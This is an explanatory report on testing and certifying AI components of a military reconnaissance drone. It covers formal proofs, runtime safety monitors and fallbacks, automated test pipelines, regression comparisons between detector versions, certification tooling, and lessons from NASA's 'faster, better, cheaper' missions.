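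EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that build on existing fuzz tests, which feed unusual data into a library to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test checks only the inputs it generates, while the proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes for 239 of these test programs. They rule out crashes and memory errors within a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux system, so a programme whose drone uses another kind of chip could not simply reuse them.

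Nobody has to read the 180 million lines, because a small, verified proof checker rejects any invalid step and makes the model try again. Invented steps therefore do no harm, a point Kleppmann (2025) made in *Prediction* before this work appeared. For another task, Theorem's *lf-lean* used language models to translate all 1,276 statements of a logic textbook from one proof language to another and verify the translation. This took about two person-days of human effort. The company estimates that the job would have taken about 2.75 person-years by hand, roughly 300 times as long.

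Language models can also write the verification tools. Two researchers used the coding assistant Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in VNN-COMP 2026. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

People still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, so writing those becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but the autopilot with misplaced brackets supports their warning. A proof would have exposed that mistake only if somebody had separately specified that the drone should carry on while the radio link works. If a language model had derived the specification from the faulty code, the proof would have confirmed the faulty behaviour as correct.

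If proofs took less work, they could replace much of the testing for crashes in the drone's video decoder and radio software. They could also show that the program running the detector never reads outside its memory. But that program handles the network's weights as data, so the detector could miss every truck even if the program passed every proof. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore presents formal methods as a complement to physical testing.

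### How a runtime safeguard works

When engineers cannot prove that a learned component is safe, they can use something simpler to keep the system safe. The guidebook calls this a runtime assurance architecture, and the standards body ASTM International has published a practice, F3269, for using it on aircraft. Here is how it might work if a learned controller flew the drone low between hills.

| Part | On the drone | Checking needed |
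|---|---|---|
| Unverified controller | Network that chooses the flight path | Enough to show that it is useful |
| Monitor | Code that compares the drone's height with a stored map | Full rigour |
| Switching rule | Code that hands over control below a set height | Full rigour |
| Verified fallback | Hand-written climb to a safe height | Full rigour |

The switching rule has to act while the fallback can still succeed. If the drone never sinks faster than *w*, the handover takes *t* seconds and the fallback accelerates the drone upwards at *c*, the greatest height it can lose is

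*wt* + *w*²/(2*c*).

Descending at 10 metres per second, the drone loses 5 metres of height during a half-second handover and another 10 metres while braking at 5 metres per second squared. With a further 10 metres allowed for errors in the map and the height measurement, the switch must happen 25 metres above the highest ground within reach. This calculation holds whatever the network commands, so engineers can rely on it without understanding the network. They only need to check the delay, the acceleration and the size of the errors.

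This can greatly reduce the flying needed. Suppose testers fly 300 hours without a takeover, then stage 299 takeovers without a failure. They can then be at least 90 percent confident that there is at most one takeover per 100 hours and at most one failure per 100 takeovers. Multiplying these limits gives at most one collision per 10,000 hours, with about a hundredth of the flying that a direct test would need.

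A similar multiplication did not help with operators and false boxes, because testers could not produce the good detector's false boxes on demand. They can stage takeovers, however, by sending the drone down towards the limit at different speeds and over different ground. The staged takeovers must still resemble the ones the network would cause.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known safeguard of this kind protects against human failures, such as fighter pilots blacking out in hard turns or losing track of where the ground is. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping operational F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. When that path is about to come within a safety margin of the terrain, the system rolls the wings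 level, pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona and his F-16 went into a steep dive. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered the aircraft. By 2019 the system had saved eight pilots and seven F-16s in seven incidents, and the count has risen since. The air force also introduced it on the F-35 in 2019, about seven years earlier than planned.

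This is strong evidence that a simple safeguard can prevent one well-defined kind of accident, but weaker evidence that safeguards reduce testing, because Auto GCAS took decades of research and flight trials and nobody used it to justify testing the pilots less. Applying the idea to AI is newer, though the X-62A, a modified F-16 that learned controllers can fly, hands control back to its conventional flight system when it reaches a limit.

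The designers gave the system three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

### Where the safeguard argument fails

Advocates of runtime safeguards claim that, with these in place, only the monitor, the switching rule and the fallback need fully rigorous verification. MIL-STD-882E only partly supports this. Adding an independent safeguard that has time to intervene lowers the software criticality index from 1 to 2 for a critical hazard, but for a catastrophic hazard the index stays at 1, the level that requires the most checking.

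The claim also assumes that a safe fallback exists. An F-16 about to hit a hill can pull up, but a drone that climbs away from a hill over enemy territory may fly into view of an air-defence radar. Landing could let the enemy capture it. Switching off a jammer that protects other aircraft is no safer than leaving it on. In such cases the programme has to judge which of two dangers is worse, and a proof that the fallback avoids one of them isn't enough to decide that.

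False alarms are the next difficulty. If the drone needs rescuing once in every 10,000 flight hours and the monitor takes over needlessly once in every 100, operators will see 100 false takeovers for every real one. A wider safety margin causes more of them. If satellite navigation jamming raises the possible height error from 10 to 40 metres, the handover height rises from 25 to 55 metres, and the drone can no longer fly a mission at 50 metres. Testers therefore have to measure how often the safeguard interrupts useful flying, as well as whether it prevents crashes.

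Sharing a sensor between the controller and its monitor can remove most of the monitor's benefit. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an accident happens once in a million hours. But if 1 percent of the controller's errors come from a faulty height sensor that also misleads the monitor, an accident happens about once in 91,000 hours. Verifying the monitor's code would not reveal this problem, because the code would respond correctly to the wrong height. The programme needs a second source of height, such as a radar altimeter alongside satellite navigation, and tests in which one source gives false readings.

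Misidentification is harder because no simple limit defines it. A monitor could use the drone's height and camera angle to calculate how large each boxed object is on the ground, and reject anything under 2 metres or over 25 metres long. That would remove some false boxes, but a hay baler would pass because it is about the size of a small truck. For a weapon, a monitor could also block attacks outside an approved area or without an operator's consent. These rules limit where a mistake can do harm, but a weapon that meets all of them could still hit a civilian truck inside the area.

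A programme could add a monitor that flags pictures unlike those used in training. Such a monitor is usually a learned component itself, so testers would need representative pictures to measure how often it fails, just as they do for the detector. A monitor that instead checks the boxes the detector draws can't catch a truck under netting if the detector draws no box around it.

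## Automating tests and certification, and re-testing after updates

A proof about the autopilot's code can remain valid through many updates to the detector, but a measured hit rate applies only to the version tested. If the developers retrain the detector every month, the programme must decide each month whether the new version may replace the old one. Software companies handle frequent changes through continuous integration, in which every change to the code automatically starts a build and a set of tests. The same approach can remove much repeated labour from military machine learning, but the programme must still decide which earlier test results apply to the new version.

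### An automated pipeline for the detector

*Optimizing Defense AI with Simulation-Driven CI/CD* (Dorn, Ulloa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a pipeline of this kind at General Atomics, which makes military drones. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), an annex to the agency's white paper, gives similar advice. The approach has roughly six steps when applied to the drone's detector.

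| Step | What the software does | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Records the code, weights, settings and training pictures, and packages the program to run the same way on any computer | A trained model |
| Data checks | Looks for duplicates, missing marks and changed file formats | Marked pictures |
| Regression tests | Repeats earlier tests to see whether anything that worked has broken | Pass marks |
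| Simulation runs | Builds scenes from written descriptions and flies the drone through them | A simulator checked against live flights |
| Comparison with the fielded version | Lists every vehicle that only one version finds | A limit on new mistakes |
| Release decision | Rejects a version that fails, and sends the other results to an official | The official's judgement |

Developers train the model before the pipeline starts. The European annex keeps training separate because training needs scarce processors and many attempts, so including it in the pipeline would delay every small change to the code.

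For the regression tests, the annex recommends a "golden data set", a fixed collection used to test every version. It also recommends metamorphic tests, which check how two outputs relate. For example, if the software mirrors a picture left to right, the detector's boxes should move to the mirrored positions. The programme can run this test on any flight video because nobody has to label the vehicles in the video, but a detector that misses a vehicle in both the original and the mirrored picture still passes.

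The comparison can continue in the field through shadow running. The new version processes the same live video as the fielded one, but the operator sees only the fielded version's boxes. Testers learn how the new version handles real weather and a real radio link without risking a mission, but they don't learn how operators would react to its boxes.

### How much the pipeline saves

Dorn and colleagues estimated the saving with GOMS, a method that divides a task into keystrokes, mouse movements, mental decisions and waits, and gives each an average time. Their example was a simple AI function that outputs basic flight commands.

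| Task | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Build and package a component | 2 to 3 hours | Under 5 minutes |
| Test a component by itself | 4 to 9 hours | Under 5 minutes |
| Test its connections to other components | 2 to 3 days | 15 to 30 minutes |
| Set up a simulation | 1 to 3 days | Under 1 hour |
| Run the simulation tests | 1 to 2 hours | 20 to 30 minutes |
| Whole release | 10 to 15 hours of a person's time | 2 to 3 hours of computing |

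The paper estimates that manual effort falls by 80 to 90 percent overall. A large reduction is plausible, since starting scripts and filing logs are easy to automate, but the figure comes from a model of the work, not from timing real releases. The last row of the table compares a person's hours with a computer's. The rows above it mix both with elapsed days, so they do not add up to the total. The paper also says that test coverage improved but gives no measurement, and the published text still has "X%" in two places where a result should be.

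The estimate also leaves out the work of building and maintaining the pipeline. If that work takes 1,000 hours and the pipeline saves ten hours per release, the programme breaks even after 100 releases. That is about five months for a team that releases every working day and more than eight years for one that releases monthly. Several programmes sharing one pipeline would break even sooner.

Automating the tests may hardly reduce the calendar time an update takes. Suppose an update to the detector takes 20 working days: five to label new images, two to run the tests, ten to get and use a slot on the range, and three to obtain approval. If the tests run overnight instead, the update still takes about 18 days. People still have to set the pass marks, identify unfamiliar trucks in the images and fly the drone. To save the ten days on the range, somebody has to decide that this update does not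 need a live trial.

### The Pentagon's shared test tools

Many programmes need the same data checks and robustness tests, so the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) set out to provide them centrally. Its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) was to be a set of interoperable software tools for testing many kinds of model, according to CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022).

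OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* describes tools that programmes can now use. DataEval finds duplicates and outliers, detects biases that a model could exploit as shortcuts, and compares operational data with training data. The Natural Robustness Toolkit alters pictures to imitate difficult operating conditions. The Explainable AI Toolkit highlights the parts of a picture that influenced a model's answer, and a results store lets testers compare runs. According to its documentation, DataEval works with the other tools when datasets and models follow a common format.

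The drone's testers could use DataEval to check whether January's video differs from the summer training pictures before anyone marks a frame. They would still have to mark some frames to learn whether the hit rate had fallen. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) sets the goal of helping testers without machine-learning expertise reach "an ~80-90% solution". This figure refers to the intended quality of their work, so it is not evidence that the tools save 80 or 90 percent of the effort.

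JATIC was still available in July 2026, when CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* listed it as a resource, but its future is less clear. Kitware, which develops two of the tools, received a $2.2 million contract for a second phase in November 2024 (Kitware, 2024), and Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* gives its length as one year. In August 2025 the deputy defence secretary placed CDAO under the department's research and engineering chief, according to CRS's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Kitware's two toolkits are open source, so programmes can keep using them even if the funding stops.

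The department has also asked industry for a separate evaluation system called Mystic Depot (Jamison, 2026, *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*). It would test newly released models, including agents, against government benchmarks. The department clearly needs such testing because it wants to adopt these models within 30 days. JATIC's tools deal mainly with images, so the two could coexist.

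### When a better average hides new mistakes

Suppose the programme runs the old and new detectors on the same 1,600 stored sightings. The old one finds 1,544 vehicles (96.5 percent) and the new one finds 1,560 (97.5 percent).

| | New version finds it | New version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version found it** | 1,520 | 24 | 1,544 |
| **Old version missed it** | 40 | 16 | 56 |
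| **Total** | 1,560 | 40 | 1,600 |

The new version finds 40 vehicles that the old one missed and misses 24 that the old one found. The averages show only the net gain of 16, which would be the same if the new version had found 16 more vehicles and missed none that the old one found. Testers have to compare the two versions' results vehicle by vehicle to detect the new misses.

The 24 new misses matter more if they have something in common. Of the 1,600 sightings, 1,440 are on open road and 160 are beside trees.

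| Place | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Open road | 1,400 of 1,440 (97.2%) | 1,434 of 1,440 (99.6%) |
| Beside trees | 144 of 160 (90.0%) | 126 of 160 (78.8%) |

Training can produce this result because it reduces the average error over all the training pictures. If most of the new pictures show open roads, adjusting the weights to suit them can lower that average while making the detector worse at finding trucks under branches. On missions split equally between the two settings, the new version would find about 89 percent of vehicles, compared with about 94 percent for the old one. An enemy who noticed this weakness would park beside trees, where the new version is more likely to miss vehicles.

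Testing both versions on the same vehicles also makes the comparison more precise, because differences between easy and difficult vehicles largely cancel out. In this example, the comparison is as precise as testing each version on a separate set of about 2,330 vehicles. The evidence for an overall improvement is still borderline. If the two versions were equally good and the sightings were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 24 about 6 percent of the time.

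Forbidding any new miss would block almost every update. The new version lost 24 of 1,544 vehicles, or about 1.6 percent. At that rate, a list of just 50 ordinary cases that must never regress would stop more than half of new versions. It is more workable to forbid new misses only in a short list of cases where a miss would be serious, and to require a minimum hit rate in each important condition.

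The programme could also run both versions and show every box that either one draws. Together they find 1,584 of the 1,600 vehicles, or 99 percent, including all those the old version found. But the operator sees the false boxes from both, and the drone needs enough computing power to run two detectors.

### Deciding which evidence survives an update

Old evidence is still valid if nothing it depends on has changed. When engineers collect evidence, they therefore need to record what it depends on, including the software version, camera, operating conditions and intended use.

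| What changed | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot's rule for flying home | The detector's hit rate | Tests of the rule and of any code that uses it |
| The detector's weights, after retraining | Tests of the autopilot | Hit rate, false boxes and results in each condition |
| The processor that runs the detector | Hit rate, if the boxes on both processors agree closely enough | That agreement, and the detector's speed |
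| The camera | Tests of the autopilot's rule for flying home | Hit rate on the new camera's pictures, and the simulator's match with live flights |
| The enemy's camouflage nets | Tests of the ordinary code | Hit rate against the new nets |
| The use, from helping an analyst to cueing a weapon | Hit rate in the same conditions | The safety assessment and trials with operators |

Tracing lets the autopilot's testers repeat only the tests that involve a changed line of code, but they can't use it to justify skipping any test of the detector's behaviour after retraining. Running the new detector on stored pictures takes little labour. Live flights and operator trials are the expensive part. If the new detector makes the same kinds of false detections as the old one, the earlier operator trials may still apply, but they would be weaker evidence if it started confusing hay balers with trucks.

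Once the programme knows which evidence is usable, it can look for the cheapest combination that supports every claim. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a version of weighted set cover, a standard optimisation problem. Suppose an update requires new evidence on false boxes, tree cover and processing speed. A day on the range costs £20,000 and covers all three. Replaying stored video costs £500 and covers the first two, and a bench test of speed costs £1,000. The cheapest option is to combine the replay and the bench test, for £1,500. But if the stored video comes from an old camera, the replay does not support the claims and this answer is wrong. The paper's method requires someone to decide beforehand which evidence applies, so it automates only the easier part of the decision.

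Stored pictures also become less useful when developers use the test results to adjust later versions, because the detector may end up fitted to those particular pictures. Release decisions should therefore be based on the independent testers' hidden set, and the testers should replace part of it regularly.

Repeated attempts at release raise the chance that an inadequate detector passes, even if every test uses new pictures. Suppose each test has a 5 percent chance of passing a detector that is not good enough. If the developers submit twelve inadequate versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 46 percent. To keep the yearly risk at 5 percent, the risk per test must be only about 0.4 percent. A test that allows no misses and is meant to show a miss rate of at most 5 percent then needs 107 sightings instead of 59. Programmes should count release attempts, because a fast pipeline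 makes it easy to repeat them.

### Automating certification

Certification adds further delay because officials must read the evidence and decide whether it meets the standard. In 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced the Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) programme to help them do this faster. DARPA's *Expediting Software Certification for Military Systems, Platforms* (2019) describes evaluators searching through large numbers of documents and reaching judgements that vary with their expertise and biases. They also have to re-evaluate a component whenever a new system uses it.

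In *DesCert*, ARCOS researchers Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) built evidence generation into the design of new software. Engineers state what each software component must do, and analysis tools check the code against those statements. The results go into the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK), a database that other ARCOS teams developed. RACK brings material from requirements tools, code repositories and build systems into one linked store (Vanderbilt University, *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*). DARPA also wanted each item to carry a record of its origin. An official could then look up which test supports the drone's rule for flying home, who ran it and on which version.

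Other tools assemble this evidence into assurance cases and check the reasoning. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) breaks each claim into an object, a property and an environment. In the claim "the autopilot flies home safely in strong wind", the object is the autopilot, the property is flying home safely and the environment is strong wind. A logic program then looks for gaps and contradictions. If all the evidence comes from calm weather, the program can flag the mismatch. The check depends on somebody describing the environments correctly, and a false test report with the right labels would still pass.

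Reusing component evaluations could bring the largest saving. DARPA's *ARCOS* proposes evaluating a component once and spreading that effort over every system that uses it. If three drones use the same video decoder, officials could accept the evidence for it once and examine only how each drone connects to it.

GE Research (2022), which led a $10.5 million ARCOS project, said that re-certifying modest code changes could take a year and cost $5 million. Avoiding three of these re-certifications would save more than the project cost. But this is a contractor's example of how bad the existing process can be, not an average, and neither DARPA nor its contractors published a comparable figure from the end of the programme.

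Later accounts are encouraging but vague. At a 2024 conference, a DARPA official called the technology viable but asked whether the whole department could adopt it and whether people without PhDs could use it, Judson reported. Lockheed Martin has since tried ArcCert, a tool that began under DARPA, on certification against DO-178 and a US military airworthiness handbook. Users reported spending less time and effort on preparation, but Traub's *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* gives no figure. Anyone can try the tools through a Vanderbilt University portal (*ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open*), so a programme could measure the saving itself.

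ARCOS was also aimed at conventional software. Murugesan and colleagues demonstrated their method on ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot, and report other cases from avionics and nuclear reactors. These projects use AI mainly to extract terms from documents or gather evidence. RACK could record that the detector's hit rate was measured with last month's weights, which would be useful after an update. But an evaluation of the detector would not carry over to another aircraft as easily as one of the video decoder, because a different height or camera could change the detector's hit rate.

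### Rapid software changes on the X-62A

The X-62A, a modified F-16, shows how quickly engineers can change software in a flight-test programme. Under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, developers loaded learned controllers into the aircraft in early December 2022 and flew it several times over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By September 2023 it was flying practice dogfights against a crewed F-16.

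DefenseScoop (2024) and Edwards Air Force Base both give the official figures of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of at least 4,700 lines per flight. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* adds that the flights took place in three periods and that the controllers were reprogrammed almost daily.

These numbers show how much the team changed the software, but not how thoroughly it tested each change. A line count is also a poor measure of retraining, which can alter a controller's behaviour completely without changing a line of code. The 21 flights are weak evidence of reliability. If one unchanged version had flown all of them without a failure, testers could claim with 95 percent confidence only that it fails on at most about 13 percent of flights. Because the software kept changing, there is even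 less evidence for any single version.

Several safeguards let the team fly software that it had barely tested in the air. Besides the automatic handover to its conventional flight system, the aircraft carried pilots who could switch the AI off, though they reportedly never had to during the dogfights. The team also started with the less dangerous manoeuvres, going from defensive to offensive to nose-to-nose, according to a Test Pilot School officer quoted by The Washington Times (2024). An earlier AI, which beat a human pilot five times in a simulator, had not learned the rules that keep pilots safe, according to the same article.

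Much of the aircraft's safety therefore depended on the safeguards around the controllers. As long as these stayed the same, engineers could replace a controller without showing again that the aircraft would stay within its limits. A change to the safeguards would need much more checking. Public accounts do not break down the changed lines between the controllers and the software around them.

In August 2026 Bennet (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, reported that the school had completed two accelerated X-62A test programmes in parallel. AI controllers using an infrared sensor carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that the air force has also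 begun testing AI controls on standard F-16s, and DARPA says engineers added those controls without changing the jet's core software.

The reconnaissance drone could copy the fixed boundary but not the pilot on board, and no such boundary would catch a missed truck.

### Evidence with an expiry date

Evidence can go out of date even if nobody changes the software. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) quotes a description of the assurance case as "a living, cradle-to-grave document", which engineers update with evidence from service. For the drone, this means stating when each result lapses. The hit rate might lapse when the developers retrain the detector, the unit moves to snowy country or intelligence reports describe a new net. It might also lapse after six months, because an important change can go unnoticed.

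An expiry date set too early wastes range time on repeat tests, and one set too late leaves the unit relying on outdated figures. The programme can start with a short period and lengthen it if repeated tests give similar results. After a result expires, the unit could still fly the drone and use the boxes as hints, as long as an analyst checks the full picture and nobody treats the absence of boxes as proof that the road is empty.

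Monitoring between tests is difficult because the drone has no record of the vehicles it misses. The European annex recommends logging inputs and outputs, since the correct answers often arrive late. Software can then look for changes in the pictures or in the detector's confidence, but this can produce false alarms and miss real failures. Snow changes almost every pixel, though the detector may still work well. A new net changes only a small part of each picture, so the hit rate could fall sharply without setting off an alarm.

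A more direct check is to mark a random sample. Suppose the programme marks 100 independent sightings each week and investigates if the detector misses eight or more. If the true miss rate stays at 3 percent, a false alarm occurs about once in 94 weeks. If it jumps to 10 percent, the chance of detecting the change in the first week is 79 percent. A rise to 5 percent takes about eight weeks to detect on average. The people marking the video may also overlook well-hidden trucks, so some of the sample should come from places where ground reports or another sensor show what was there.

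After an alarm, the programme still has to choose a response. The annex requires any changed component to return at least to the integration stage, where engineers test it with the rest of the system, so retraining after every alarm would add testing. Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version still works in the new conditions. The programme may also have to clear an agent's faulty memories.

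Data from service can also make the next version worse. The annex warns of hidden feedback loops, in which a system influences its own training data. If developers retrain the detector only on pictures in which it drew a box, the trucks it missed never enter the training set. Developers may find those trucks if they also select some pictures at random, whether or not the detector drew a box. They need to keep these pictures separate from the ones testers use to judge the next release.

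## Checking a claim that a method is both faster and better

Suppose a supplier offers the drone programme a test tool and claims that it checks a new version of the detector in two days instead of ten and finds more faults. The programme should first ask where the ten days came from. If that is how long a team takes to mark every picture by hand, but the programme already ranks its pictures and needs only six days, the tool saves at most four days. The right baseline is the best method the programme could otherwise use, even if it is very simple. In the test-selection studies, random sampling or the network's own confidence score often did about as well as more elaborate methods.

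The programme should then compare how long the two methods take to reach the same quality, or what quality they reach in the same time. It could take an old version of the detector in which users have since found 25 faults, and use both methods to look for them.

| Time spent | Faults the current method finds | Faults the new tool finds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 8 | 15 |
| 10 days | 20 | 17 |

With these results, the tool is clearly better for a programme that has only two days. But the tool finds 15 faults in two days and the current method finds 20 in ten, so "two days instead of ten" does not compare how long each takes to find the same number. The tool does not reach 20 even if it runs for ten days. If the purpose is to estimate a hit rate, both methods should reach the same margin of error on the same mix of conditions before anyone compares their times.

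The supplier's figure of two days probably leaves out the time needed to install the tool, train staff and adapt it when the camera changes. The supplier may also have tested the tool on faults it is good at finding, without meaning to mislead. Someone else should therefore choose the faults and count the results, using a measure of success the programme wrote down beforehand.

Some faults appear only after release, so the programme should record every fault that users or later tests find in a version the tool passed. It could also keep running the old method on every fourth release. Otherwise, when the tool finds few faults, the programme may not be able to tell whether the detector has few or the tool is missing them.

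### Four grades of evidence

Evidence for a claimed gain usually falls into one of four grades:

- a stated target, where somebody predicts or estimates the gain but nobody has measured it;
- a developer's demonstration, where the people behind the method try it on cases they chose;
- an independent comparison, where people with no stake in the result run the old and new methods on the same cases;
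- a record in service, where the method has supported real decisions for long enough that missed faults would have shown up.

A programme should grade a method's speed and quality separately, because the grades can differ. A record in service is weaker than an independent comparison in one respect, because a programme that has dropped its old tests can no longer tell what they would have found. The best-supported methods have both a service record and an independent comparison.

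### When a simulator pays for itself

Suppose a simulator for the drone costs 40 staff-weeks to build and 2 staff-weeks per release to maintain, and saves 8 staff-weeks of testing per release. After *n* releases, the programme has saved

8*n* − 2*n* − 40 = 6*n* − 40 staff-weeks.

The programme is 4 staff-weeks behind after the sixth release and 2 ahead after the seventh. If the simulator misses a fault that the old tests would have caught, and the repair takes 30 staff-weeks, the net saving after *n* releases falls to 6*n* − 70 staff-weeks. The programme then does not break even until the twelfth release. With monthly releases, breaking even takes a year instead of seven months.

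| What happens | Release at which the simulator pays for itself |
|---|---|
| Everything goes as planned | 7th |
| The simulator misses one fault that the old tests would have caught | 12th |
| The simulator catches one such fault that the old tests would have missed | 2nd |
| The real saving is 5 staff-weeks per release, not 8 | 14th |
| The programme runs both methods for the first three releases | 11th |

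One missed fault uses up as much staff time as the simulator saves over five releases, so the number of faults each method misses can matter more than the hours it takes. If the simulator misses one extra fault every ten releases, its average net saving halves to 3 staff-weeks per release. If it misses one extra fault every five releases, it saves no staff time on average.

Running both methods for three releases gives up 24 staff-weeks of savings, which is less than the cost of one missed fault. It is therefore worth running both if the programme thinks the comparison has a good chance of exposing such a fault.

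The calculation counts labour, including the work of repairing the fault. It leaves out calendar time and what happens to a unit that relied on the detector before the repair.

### The auditors' case for early, repeated testing

In its December 2025 review of weapons testing, GAO argues that the Pentagon could deliver weapons sooner if it tested them differently. It recommends four practices from its earlier study of leading companies: involve testers when planning the purchase, test in repeated cycles, use digital models, and collect users' opinions throughout. The companies aim first for a "minimum viable product", the simplest version worth giving to customers, and then improve it. Their models include digital twins, which are updated with data from the real product. A digital thread gives everyone involved the same up-to-date information.

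The auditors found several delays that involving testers earlier might prevent. Air Force testers said negotiating for a contractor's data and models had sometimes taken an extra year. Testers who help to plan the purchase can ask for that access in the contract, but officials from nearly half of the eight programmes reviewed had not sought their input. Officials at the Air Force Test Center also said testers had historically waited for a signed final report before sharing their findings, which delayed repairs.

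The review mainly checks whether Pentagon policies require the four practices, and does not measure how much time they save. The auditors chose the eight programmes partly because they might be using modern design tools or test methods, and say the sample cannot represent weapons programmes in general. None of the eight had acquisition strategies or test plans that considered using digital twins and threads to test in repeated cycles. The auditors therefore had no group of weapons programmes following the practices to compare with the rest.

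Evidence from companies shows that some develop complicated products that combine hardware and software in quick cycles. A study of leading firms cannot show how many less successful ones worked the same way. Companies also learn from customers who use their products every day, while a weapon may spend years in storage before it is used against an enemy trying to defeat it. A first version of the detector that suits an analyst may not be good enough to cue a weapon. For weapons, the promised gain in speed is still a target.

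The department asked the auditors to estimate what their recommendations would cost and save. The auditors agreed that the department needs to weigh costs but gave no estimate. The department and the Navy also complained that the draft unfairly blamed testing for delays, and the auditors clarified that delays have several causes.

The department accepted seven of the 13 recommendations to make the practices policy, partly accepted five and rejected one. The rejected one would have required the Navy's test plans to include formal agreements on continuous feedback from users. The Navy replied that its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators. The department also said that its acquisition policy has to change before its test policy can require testers to be involved in planning purchases.

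All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026, according to GAO's tracking. The department planned to revise its central test policies by the end of 2026 and its acquisition policies by January 2028. The Army and Navy revisions were due by the end of 2027. Evidence from weapons programmes run under the new policies is therefore probably years away.

In November 2025 the defence secretary issued a memorandum with measures similar to several of the four practices, but it also ordered less oversight of testing. The auditors' review is not evidence for reducing oversight, because that is not one of the four practices and the auditors had not assessed the memorandum.

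### NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions

In the 1990s, NASA claimed gains in speed, quality and cost together. Its administrator, Daniel Goldin, wanted many small spacecraft instead of a few large ones, under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". Ward (2010), in *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited*, counts 16 such missions and reports that nine of the first ten succeeded. The asteroid probe NEAR launched 27 months after it received funding and cost $122 million instead of the expected $200 million. It also landed on its asteroid, although it wasn't designed to land. Mars Pathfinder cost about a fifteenth as much as the Viking mission to Mars two decades earlier.

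Five of the other six missions failed, four of them in 1999. Anyone judging the approach after ten missions would have seen a 90 percent success rate. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval would have run from about 55 to almost 100 percent, even if all the missions had been alike. But the missions differed. Spear (2000), who had managed Pathfinder and supported the approach, writes in *NASA FBC Task Final Report* that the early missions fitted their budgets fairly well, but that some later ones had cost limits that were too tight and requirements that kept growing.

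The best-known losses were the Mars Climate Orbiter and the Mars Polar Lander. NASA ran them as a single project, which cost about $190 million, roughly as much as Pathfinder, but was meant to deliver about three times as much science. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) concluded that the project was underfunded by at least 30 percent. The budget, launch date, rocket and scientific goals left little room for change, so problems increased the risk, and analysis and testing suffered. A drone programme with a fixed deadline, budget and specification faces the same danger.

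The orbiter flew too low and entered the Martian atmosphere because its contractor supplied navigation data in English instead of metric units. The mishap board found no sign that anyone had tested the relevant ground software end to end (NASA, 2000). The board also compared its findings with those of seven other investigations and studies. Problems with testing, simulation, verification or validation appeared in six of the eight.

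Engineers had tested the complete lander with its touchdown sensors wired incorrectly, so the test did not reveal that unfolding the legs could produce a false landing signal. Nobody repeated the test with the correct wiring. The assessment team thought the most probable cause of the loss was that this signal shut down the engines too early. If so, skipping the repeat test led to the loss of a spacecraft that Science News' *Reviewers see red over recent Mars programs* values at $165 million.

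The reviewers did not want NASA to abandon the approach. Spear blamed most failures on poor communication and on engineering and management mistakes, and rejected the popular saying that a project can have only two of the three gains. He also warned against shortcuts around important tests. The assessment team found that NASA had never properly defined "faster, better, cheaper", so managers disagreed about which risks were prudent. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Faster, Better, Cheaper* (2001) also called for a documented definition.

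Other changes make it hard to blame the approach alone. The number of projects tripled, according to NASA's *Enhancing Mission Success* (2000), while the agency's civil service workforce fell by 24 percent between 1993 and 1999. Inexperienced managers ran several of the failed missions. A defence programme can make the same mistake if it adopts a faster test method and immediately cuts the staff who know how to interpret the results.

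### What counts as better

NASA's success rate depends heavily on what people count. Ten of 16 missions succeeded, or 63 percent. But NASA's chief of space science, quoted by Spaceflight Now, said the agency had launched about $18 billion of space hardware since 1992 and lost only $500 million, a success rate of 97 percent by value. That figure includes large conventional missions, so it is weak evidence about the small ones.

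Ward prefers to count successes per dollar. The 16 missions, ten of which succeeded, together cost less than Cassini, a single large conventional mission to Saturn. Dillon and Madsen (2014), in *The legacy of Faster-Better-Cheaper*, applied a similar measure to all uncrewed NASA missions launched from 1974 to 2007. The "faster, better, cheaper" missions produced more scientific publications per dollar than the others, even after weighting publications by citations.

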